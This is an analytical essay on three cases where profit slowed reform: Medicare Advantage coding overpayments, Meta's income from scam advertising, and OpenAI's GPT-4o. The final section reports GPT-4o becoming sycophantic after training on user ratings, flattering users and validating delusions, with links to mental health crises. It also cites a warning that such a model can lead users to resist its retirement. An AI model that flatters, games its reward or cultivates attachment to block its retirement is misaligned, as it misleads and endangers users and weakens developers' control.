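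MedPAC gives an example using the official values for 2022. For an 80-year-old man who is not on Medicaid, Medicare paid his insurer $6,726 a year for his age and sex and $1,284 for diabetes without complications, a total of $8,010. If the insurer also reported vascular disease, Medicare added $3,620, which raised the payment by 45% to $11,630. The formula does not depend on whether anyone treats the disease, so the insurer would receive the extra money even if the man saw the same doctor and took the same drugs as before.

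### How insurers find more diagnoses

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they have little financial reason to record every condition. When they omit one, the model attributes its cost to the conditions they did record and overvalues them. An insurer that records everything collects these inflated values and is also paid for the conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, so even accurate diagnoses can lead to overpayments.

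Insurers find diagnoses in two main ways. In a chart review, staff search medical records for conditions that the doctor did not put on the claim. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks about the member's health at an annual check-up or a home visit. For 2022, MedPAC counted 9.0 million conditions that appeared only in chart reviews and 5.7 million that appeared only in assessments, with no record that anyone treated them that year. These conditions added about $34 billion to payments in 2023. Home visits produced only about a fifth of the money from assessments, roughly $3 billion, so banning them alone would have left most of the added payments in place.

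Some insurers also pay doctors to confirm lists of suspected conditions, or buy the doctors' practices. In a 2025 working paper cited by MedPAC, Meyers and colleagues found that after doctors joined corporate primary care practices, their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but the patients did not use more care.

Some of the reported diagnoses are wrong. The health department's inspector general audited diagnoses of types especially likely to be wrong and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. The error rate for all diagnoses is presumably much lower. Two other studies that MedPAC cites are more informative about ordinary codes. Kronick and colleagues found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did. Oseran and colleagues checked laboratory data and medical records and found that obesity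 was no more common among Medicare Advantage members. They did find more diabetes, so some of the difference in recorded illness is real.

Competition makes it hard for an insurer to refrain from recording more diagnoses. In a hypothetical example from MedPAC, two insurers cover identical members at a cost of $900 a month each, in a county with a benchmark of $952. The first reports an average risk score of 0.97, which lowers its benchmark to $923, and it receives 65% of the $23 difference between that benchmark and its costs, or $15. The second records more diagnoses and reports a score of 1.03, which raises its benchmark to $981, and it receives 65% of $81, or $52. The second insurer can therefore offer more than three times as much in extra benefits. It also receives more than a plan with the top quality rating and a score of 0.97, which would get $49. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner,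 told a meeting that the programme creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", Healthcare Dive reports.

### How MedPAC arrives at $76 billion

MedPAC attributes $22 billion of the excess to coding and $57 billion to what it calls favourable selection. The rest of the formula saves the government about $3 billion.

Favourable selection means that the people who join Medicare Advantage tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Two women of 75 may have the same diagnoses, but one goes to the doctor twice as often. If the woman who goes less often is more likely to choose a private plan, her insurer is paid for an average patient although she costs less. MedPAC estimates this effect mainly by comparing what people spent before they switched out of traditional Medicare with what their risk scores predicted. It found that members in 2023 would have cost 91% of the predicted amount.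 Medicare therefore paid 100/91 of their expected cost, or about 10% too much.

To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC compares the risk scores of Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare enrollees of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and attributes the remaining difference to how thoroughly insurers record diagnoses. It projects that Medicare Advantage scores will be about 10% higher than traditional Medicare scores in 2026. CMS already cuts all Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9%, which leaves them roughly 4% higher.

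Insurers and their allies dispute these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the programme, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5–2%. If that is the difference left after the 5.9% cut, coding costs $8–11 billion a year instead of $22 billion. The analysis matters because CMS, not MedPAC, sets the payments. MedPAC's method assumes that people of the same age and circumstances are equally ill on average, so if private plans attract sicker people, it counts some of that extra illness as coding. But a lower coding estimate would not change the $57 billion for selection.

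MedPAC estimates how much Medicare Advantage members would have cost in traditional Medicare, as USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* explains. In a statement quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, the industry complains that MedPAC ignores the programme's superior value. That complaint doesn't address MedPAC's comparison, because a plan may be good for its members and still cost taxpayers more.

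Critics also object that CMS's projections of traditional Medicare spending include people with only hospital coverage, who cannot join a private plan. MedPAC repeated its basic comparison for 2016 to 2023 without these people, and the result changed by no more than one percentage point except in the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

The best argument for a large excess comes from the insurers' own bids. If selection and coding had no effect, the 2026 bids would mean that insurers provide medical care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. Three recent studies estimated the actual saving at 12–16%, although two of them used small, unrepresentative samples. MedPAC's estimates imply a saving of 18%, which is much closer to the studies' range. The exact size of the excess is less certain. In 2025 MedPAC projected 20% for that year, and a year later it reduced the figure to 17%.

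### The same cut for every insurer

CMS cut all Medicare Advantage risk scores by 3.41% in each year from 2010 to 2013. Congress then set a minimum cut, which rose gradually from about 4.9% in 2014 to 5.9% in 2018. CMS can make a larger cut but never has, and its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the cut at the minimum for another year. MedPAC calculates that a full correction in 2026 would have required a 9.3% cut.

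A uniform cut also leaves most of the incentive in place. In the current model, a diagnosis of morbid obesity adds 0.186 to the score of someone over 65 who lives at home and is not on Medicaid. For 2027, CMS divides this by 1.079, to keep the average score in traditional Medicare at 1.0, and then applies the cut:

0.186 ÷ 1.079 × (1 − 0.059) = 0.162

With a base rate of $12,000 a year, the diagnosis brings in about $1,950. Without the cut it would bring in about $2,070, so the cut only slightly reduces an insurer's incentive to look for it. Insurers that do not look for extra diagnoses are subject to the same cut. In 2024 about half of the companies, with 16% of members, coded less intensively than the cut assumes, while eight companies had scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare.

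In 2016, MedPAC recommended that Congress tell CMS to use two years of diagnoses, ignore those found only in health risk assessments, and then adjust fully for any remaining difference. Using two years would capture more of the chronic conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare forget to record every year. As of 2026, the recommendation had not been adopted.

### A better model, phased in over three years

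In February 2023, CMS proposed a revised risk model, known as V28. Commenters included insurers, doctors, state agencies and patient advocates. Two months later, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2024 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2023) adopted the model but spread its introduction over three years. As planned, the model determined 33% of the risk score in 2024, 67% in 2025 and 100% in 2026.

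The revision reduced the number of diagnosis codes that affect payment from 9,797 to 7,770. CMS also gave all the diabetes categories the same value, and did the same for heart failure, according to McDermott's *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement*. Insurers had been reporting diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and the equal values removed the extra payment for reporting complications.

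The new model worked much better than a uniform cut. MedPAC found that in 2024 the old model would have put Medicare Advantage scores about 18% above those in traditional Medicare, compared with about 9% under the new one. The reduction was largest for the companies that coded most heavily. For companies whose scores were more than 25% above traditional Medicare under the old model, the gap fell by an average of 23 percentage points.

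The phase-in postponed two thirds of the reduction in 2024 and one third in 2025, which gave insurers time to adjust their bids and benefits. It cost very roughly $35 billion over the two years. This estimate comes from applying the postponed part of the reduction to what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same members, and it assumes that insurers would have bid and coded the same way if the change had come at once.

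### Audits and the Humana case

CMS can also check whether medical records support the diagnoses it has paid for, and reclaim the money if they do not. For years it recovered very little this way. Its audits of 2007 payments covered 37 contracts but recovered just $13.7 million, because CMS reclaimed money only for the 7,437 people whose records it had examined. It did not audit payments for 2008 through 2010.

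In February 2023, CMS adopted a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to everyone in the contract who was eligible for audit. If auditors examine 201 of 20,000 eligible members and find an average overpayment of $1,000, the insurer repays $201,000 under the old method and $20 million under the new one. CMS applied the rule only to payments from 2018 onwards, so for earlier years insurers could owe refunds only for the people in the samples.

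In 2012, CMS said it would reduce the refunds to allow for diagnoses that traditional Medicare itself records badly. The 2023 rule dropped this allowance, and the insurer Humana sued, arguing that CMS had changed its justification between the proposal and the final rule. In September 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule on procedural grounds, and CMS appealed. By then, CMS had announced that it would audit every eligible contract and had selected 355 for the 2019 payment year, up from 58 for 2018. As of MedPAC's March 2026 report, it was unclear how much of the money CMS could recover.

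Even perfect audits would recover only part of the extra money Medicare pays because insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would. MedPAC estimates that this extra coding will have cost Medicare $233 billion between 2007 and 2026, but an unknown share of that was for conditions patients really had. Insurers do not have to refund those payments, even if traditional Medicare would not have recorded the diagnoses.

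### The payment notices for 2026 and 2027

CMS proposes payment rules each winter and finalizes them in spring. For 2026, it finished phasing in the revised model, as proposed. Payments still rose by an average of 5.06%, according to *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* in Becker's Payer Issues.

The proposal for 2027, published in January 2026, was tougher. CMS wanted to recalculate the model with data from 2023 and 2024 instead of 2018 and 2019. It also wanted to ignore diagnoses from chart reviews if insurers could not link them to a particular visit or treatment. Average payments would have risen by only 0.09%. CMS received nearly 47,000 comments, a record. The insurers' association said it supported newer data and limits on unlinked chart reviews, but that the combined changes would leave too little money to keep up with the cost of care (AHIP 2026).

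CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) shows how the proposal changed by April.

| Effect on average payments | January proposal | April decision |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in underlying costs | +4.97% | +5.33% |
| Risk model and yearly rescaling of scores | −3.32% | −1.12% |
| Excluded sources of diagnoses | −1.53% | −1.53% |
| Other changes | −0.03% | −0.20% |
| Total | +0.09% | +2.48% |

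CMS dropped the new model, saying insurers needed more time to adjust to the one it had just finished phasing in. It kept the rule on chart reviews, which takes effect in January 2027 without a phase-in, but made an exception for members who switch insurers. The final increase was worth more than $13 billion, or about $5.3 billion per percentage point. In January, CMS (2026) had estimated that rescaling alone would lower payments by 1.50%, so the new model accounted for the other 1.82 points, or nearly $10 billion. The exception for switchers was worth about $1.3 billion.

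The lobbying probably influenced the decision to drop the model, but it does not explain the whole increase, because the higher growth figure came mainly from newer spending data. CMS also remains suspicious of insurers' coding. After the decision, its Medicare director, Chris Klomp, spoke to reporters about "gaming" of risk scores (Tiber Creek Group, 2026).

The chart-review rule may not be enough to bring scores down. CMS expects population changes and coding practices to raise them by an average of 2.50% in 2027, which is more than the rule lowers them.

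### The patients who gain

Competition has led insurers to pass much of the excess on to members, as Tullock's trap would predict. In 2026 insurers receive an average rebate of $2,660 per member, and they plan to spend about $2,400 of it on benefits such as dental care, lower charges and cheaper drug cover. The excess is about four fifths as large as total rebates.

The cost falls on taxpayers and on everyone in Medicare, including people in traditional Medicare who get none of the extra benefits. MedPAC estimates that it adds $175 a year to each person's premium. Olson's theory predicts that few people will organise over $175. Someone who may lose her dental cover has much more reason to write to her representative, and an insurer can easily tell her whom to blame.

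Members have lost little compared with the size of the payment cuts. MedPAC estimates that Medicare paid insurers 21% more in 2023 than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people, and that this excess fell to 14% in 2026 as CMS introduced the revised model. Rebates still reached a record in 2026 because insurers submitted lower bids. In plans open to everyone, though, monthly spending on extras such as dental and eye care fell from $54 per member in 2025 to $50 in 2026, and the average person could choose from 39 plans instead of 42. These small losses suggest that insurers can absorb larger cuts than they say.

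Profit has therefore delayed and weakened reform in this case without blocking it, partly because CMS can change the risk model through its yearly notice, without a vote in Congress. CMS could also present the revised model largely as a technical update. Of the 2,236 codes that stopped affecting payment, it removed only 75 specifically because insurers had too much discretion over them. It dropped most of the others when it rebuilt the categories around a newer classification of diseases.

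Rising medical costs also made the change easier. In 2026, insurers received less than they would have under the old model, but their payments still rose. The corrections proposed in January for 2027 would have offset almost all of that year's growth, and CMS backed down. Two years are too few to establish a pattern, but insurers probably accept a smaller increase more easily than none.

Some insurers stand to gain from a correction aimed at the heaviest coders, because they code fewer diagnoses and lose members to insurers that code more. This may be why the industry's association could support limits on chart reviews in principle.

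Favourable selection costs more than twice as much as coding, but no insurer has to break a rule or even record an extra diagnosis to profit from it. The most direct remedy would be to lower the benchmarks, which are written into law. In 2021, MedPAC recommended a new way of setting them, but Congress has not adopted it.

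## Scam advertising on Meta's platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $164.5 billion in 2024, almost all of it from advertising. Its automated systems decide which advertisers to accept, which ads each user sees and what each ad costs. If they miss a scam, the scammer pays for the ad like any other customer. Meta therefore gains from these errors, as the Australian government did from Robodebt's. In Meta's case, though, the victims pay the scammer, and Meta receives only what the scammer spends on ads.

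In November 2025, Reuters began publishing reports based on four years of internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the reports, along with replies from Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who called the documents "a selective view".

### How a scammer buys an ad

To buy most ads, a customer needs only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. Someone Meta has banned can open another account. Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans those it rates at 95% or higher. The rest compete in an auction for users' attention. Because Meta chooses ads according to each person's interests, people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them.

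Suppose two shops and a scammer bid for the same click. The shops offer $1.00 and $0.80, the scammer offers $1.50, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid. The scammer wins and pays $1.00. If Meta had banned the scammer, the first shop would have won and paid $0.80, so Meta earns only 20 cents more by missing the scam. Real auctions are more complicated, but Meta's total income from scam ads is probably more than it would lose by removing them.

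In 2024 Meta began using what it called "penalty bids" to charge more to suspected scammers who fell below the 95% threshold. Suppose the system now counts only half of a scammer's bid. A bid of $1.50 counts as $0.75 and loses. A bid of $2.50 still wins, but the scammer pays $2.00, because half of that matches the first shop's bid of $1.00. The penalty drives out some scammers and doubles what Meta earns from the one who stays. Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. If so, the higher prices did not make up for the ads Meta lost.

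The 95% threshold is harder to defend. If the estimates are accurate, 1,000 advertisers rated at 90% include 900 scammers and 100 honest businesses, and Meta bans none of them. A company would choose 95% if it thought banning an honest advertiser was 19 times as bad as admitting a scammer (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). Some caution is reasonable, since a small business may depend on its ads. But Meta loses revenue when it bans either kind of advertiser, while its users bear the losses from scams. Meta was also more lenient with larger customers. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders had more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

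### What Meta expected to earn

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. In May 2025 the company's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

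Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. In a November 2024 document, they wrote that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

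### A limit on lost revenue

According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit came to about $135 million. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake.

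The table applies that limit to three hypothetical detection models. It assumes that there is $3.5 billion worth of scam ads to find in six months and that Meta loses the full price of every ad it blocks.

| Detection model | Ad revenue flagged | Share that is really scams | Scam ads it could stop | Scam ads stopped under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | $1 billion | 80% | $800 million | $108 million |
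| Good | $2 billion | 90% | $1.8 billion | $121.5 million |
| Perfect | $3.5 billion | 100% | $3.5 billion | $135 million |

The perfect model finds more than four times as many scams as the fair one, but the team can stop only 25% more, and that improvement comes entirely from no longer blocking honest ads. Meta still collects about 96% of the scam revenue. If other advertisers fill the empty ad slots, as in the auction above, each dollar of blocked scam ads costs Meta only 20 cents. The team could then block $675 million, still less than a fifth of the scam revenue.

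Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give his account some support. After presenting a plan to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the supposed limit. Meta could have met the target and stayed within the limit only if other advertisers replaced most of the lost income, or if much of the work fell outside the limit.

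However, the targets were modest. Meta planned to reduce the share to 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, which would leave more than half the original share after three years. Staff worried that a sudden drop in this income would upset the company's business projections. Governments face a similar problem with savings they have already booked.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have removed many more scams with the tools it had. The Chinese government bars its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion on such ads in 2024. Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In the second half of that year, a special team cut the share to 9%.

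Meta then asked the team to pause, after what was described in a document as an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. At 2024 revenue, the difference between 9% and 16% is about $1.3 billion a year. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China.

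The agencies that sell Meta's ads in China also gained, because Meta paid them a commission of roughly 10%. When the software flagged an ad bought through one of the largest agencies, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than three quarters of that spending came from accounts protected in this way. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

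### Meta's reply

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. He said Meta made the estimate to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud and other abuses, and then spent the money. He also said the company fights scams aggressively because users, legitimate advertisers and Meta do not want them, and that it had substantially increased its staff working on scam ads.

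He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. A year later, the company said that in the previous 12 months it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams, according to *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

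The fall in user reports is better evidence than the removals, which can rise because scammers post more ads. But people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports of scam messages it received each week. The removals also cannot be compared with the 15 billion scam ads a day, because that figure counts every time a user sees an ad. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing its corrected estimate.

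### Checking who the advertisers are

Critics most often ask Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser. Google announced in 2020 that it would do so gradually, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff thought they could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. They estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels, because some advertisers would fail the checks or stay away. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025, then cancelled the announcement. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools, and that 70% of revenue already came from verified advertisers.

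In 2024 Taiwan's regulators required large platforms to verify all advertisers, and told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, so the company complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says that ads for investment scams fell by 96%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification cut scam ads by at most 29%. Meta's figure is probably the better guide to the effect of verification alone, because the ministry's covers only one type of scam and includes the effect of other measures, such as the ministry's AI system for scanning ads. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, so the threat of fines influenced the company far more than the actual fines did.

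Part of the improvement came from shifting harm to users in other countries. When Meta blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere, which recovered much of the revenue.

In Japan, Meta avoided a similar requirement. Officials judged the company's progress by searching its public ad library, so staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from the platforms. But officials could then no longer use the searches to tell how common scams were among the ads nobody had searched for.

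### Lawsuits and regulators

These regulators and critics all want Meta to repair its advertising system, which honest businesses use to find customers, rather than end it. They are therefore arguing about how much fraud Meta must remove and how much income it must give up. Meta can truthfully say that it is already making repairs while it still earns most of that income.

In the United States, Blumenthal and Hawley (2025), two senators from opposing parties, asked federal regulators to investigate Meta and make it give up its profits from fraudulent ads. The Securities and Exchange Commission was already examining Meta's ads for financial scams, according to the internal documents. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, but Simon (2026) reported the following September that Meta was still seeking dismissal. Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, seeking an injunction, penalties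 and restitution for victims, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue, as its Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*.

Private plaintiffs have had little success against Meta. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed two proposed class actions over investment scams that had cost people nearly $30 million, because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). Meta also relies on Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. It has used that defence against a suit over ads that showed real financial advisers' faces without their consent (Stanciuc 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

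BLB&G's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed by Santa Clara County and its outside lawyers, alleges that Meta's own tools, including AI, create and improve scam ads. If a court agrees, Meta will find it harder to argue that it merely displays other people's material. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters had tested Meta's tools by submitting ads that asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's software offered him ten alternatives, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

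The rules have changed little outside a few markets such as Taiwan and Singapore. A bill in Congress, the SCAM Act, would require platforms to verify advertisers, but supporters were still petitioning for its passage in October 2026 (Resistbot's *Congress*). In September, *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) complained that platforms still had no standard verification process, so scammers could move from one platform to another.

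On 3 December 2026, after an investigation of more than two and a half years, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) calls for effective ways to identify who is behind each ad, such as verification, and easier reporting of suspected scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and can contest them before a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. That is over 12 times the penalties staff had expected and more than a year's income from the riskiest ads, but Meta would pay the fine once, while the ads bring in money every year.

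## OpenAI's GPT-4o

Scam victims gain nothing from Meta's errors, but many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o valued the behaviour that worried its critics. OpenAI released this large language model in May 2024 and made it the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Updates in early 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them beyond reason. OpenAI withdrew the worst update within days but did not permanently remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026, after an earlier attempt had failed.

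### How user ratings rewarded flattery

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them on such things as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

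Here is an example of how that can happen, using invented numbers. Someone asks the model about a weak business plan, and it can reply honestly or flatter her. The main signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
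| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each move 20% of the weight to user ratings, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one after either change alone. Both changes together take the weight on user ratings past one third, the point above which the flattering reply scores higher and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People usually rate a reply when they read it, before acting on its advice and finding out whether it was any good.

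### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version, known internally as HH, through standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave HH to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

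The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. One team member said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, specifically to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a specific objection rather than a vague unease. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

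Managers released HH because users in a trial liked it, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call". The trial could not have resolved the testers' objection, because they were worried about why people liked the model and the trial measured only whether they did.

### Four days to a rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly started mocking it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete about four days after HH had reached all users.

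OpenAI had an earlier version ready, and nobody had yet grown used to HH. The loudest users wanted HH removed. OpenAI gave up the higher rate of users returning daily that it had seen in the trial, but it had held that gain for less than a week.

The rollback fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI restored a March update known as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding.

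GG then remained the default into the summer. The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available too briefly to explain much of this. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April, had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.

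### Removed and restored in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. Old conversations would reopen in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. According to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), one reason for the abrupt change was that OpenAI wanted to get rid of a confusing menu of models, which had led many people to stay with the default and miss better ones. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

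GPT-5, the replacement, was safer because it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users protested at once and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model. Free users did not get it back.

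OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. That may be true, but it does not explain why only paying users got the model back. OpenAI stood to lose subscription fees only if paying users left. The model may also have been too expensive to offer for free.

OpenAI then tried a partial fix. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to GPT-5 or a slower reasoning model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This kept GPT-4o available for ordinary use while limiting it where it seemed most dangerous, but it also interrupted the conversations that many of GPT-4o's supporters valued it for most.

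### What users stood to lose

GPT-4o's appeal was hard to separate from its risk, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. OpenAI's researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the ones users preferred. GPT-4o became good at building an emotional connection, often by mirroring people's feelings and encouraging them. Such replies can comfort someone who doubts her own worth, but they can also confirm the beliefs of someone losing touch with reality.

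Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said the model had made her more confident, and she feared that removing it could lead to suicides. Such accounts cannot show what would have happened with another model, but neither can many accounts of harm.

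*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who ran a creative business called the model's sudden loss "a huge blow". Posts about losing the freedom to choose a model were more likely to use the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who complain in public may exaggerate, so the percentages are a better guide to the protest than to GPT-4o's users in general.

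Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. About 22,900 posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could fall into two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an existing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style or quality of replies | 31% |
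| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, challenges the popular complaint that the later models had lost their empathy. It suggests that theories of attachment support reading the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. That reading fits many of the posts, but it leaves out people who had spent months learning how to get good work from GPT-4o. They had to start again even if GPT-5 was better on average. Grief is also a real harm, whether or not the grieving person has compared the models accurately.

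The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional connection can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The flaw itself would then make the model harder to retire. The warning deserves attention, but people could also use it to dismiss any satisfied customer as a victim of manipulation. Estrella and Lampret had specific reasons for wanting the model, and a developer that wants them to give it up has to offer something that meets the same needs.

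The campaign's supporters were active, unlike the passive members of Olson's large groups. Posting a complaint took almost no effort, and each person had a strong personal reason to do it. Wu found that 6,270 accounts wrote all the posts, an average of nearly ten each.

### Growth targets and the model's appeal

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the same appeal. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI credited the model with big increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

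In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 became the default, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That month OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot, after Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. A spokeswoman said OpenAI aimed for "healthy engagement" and tracked whether people returned because return visits showed that ChatGPT was useful.

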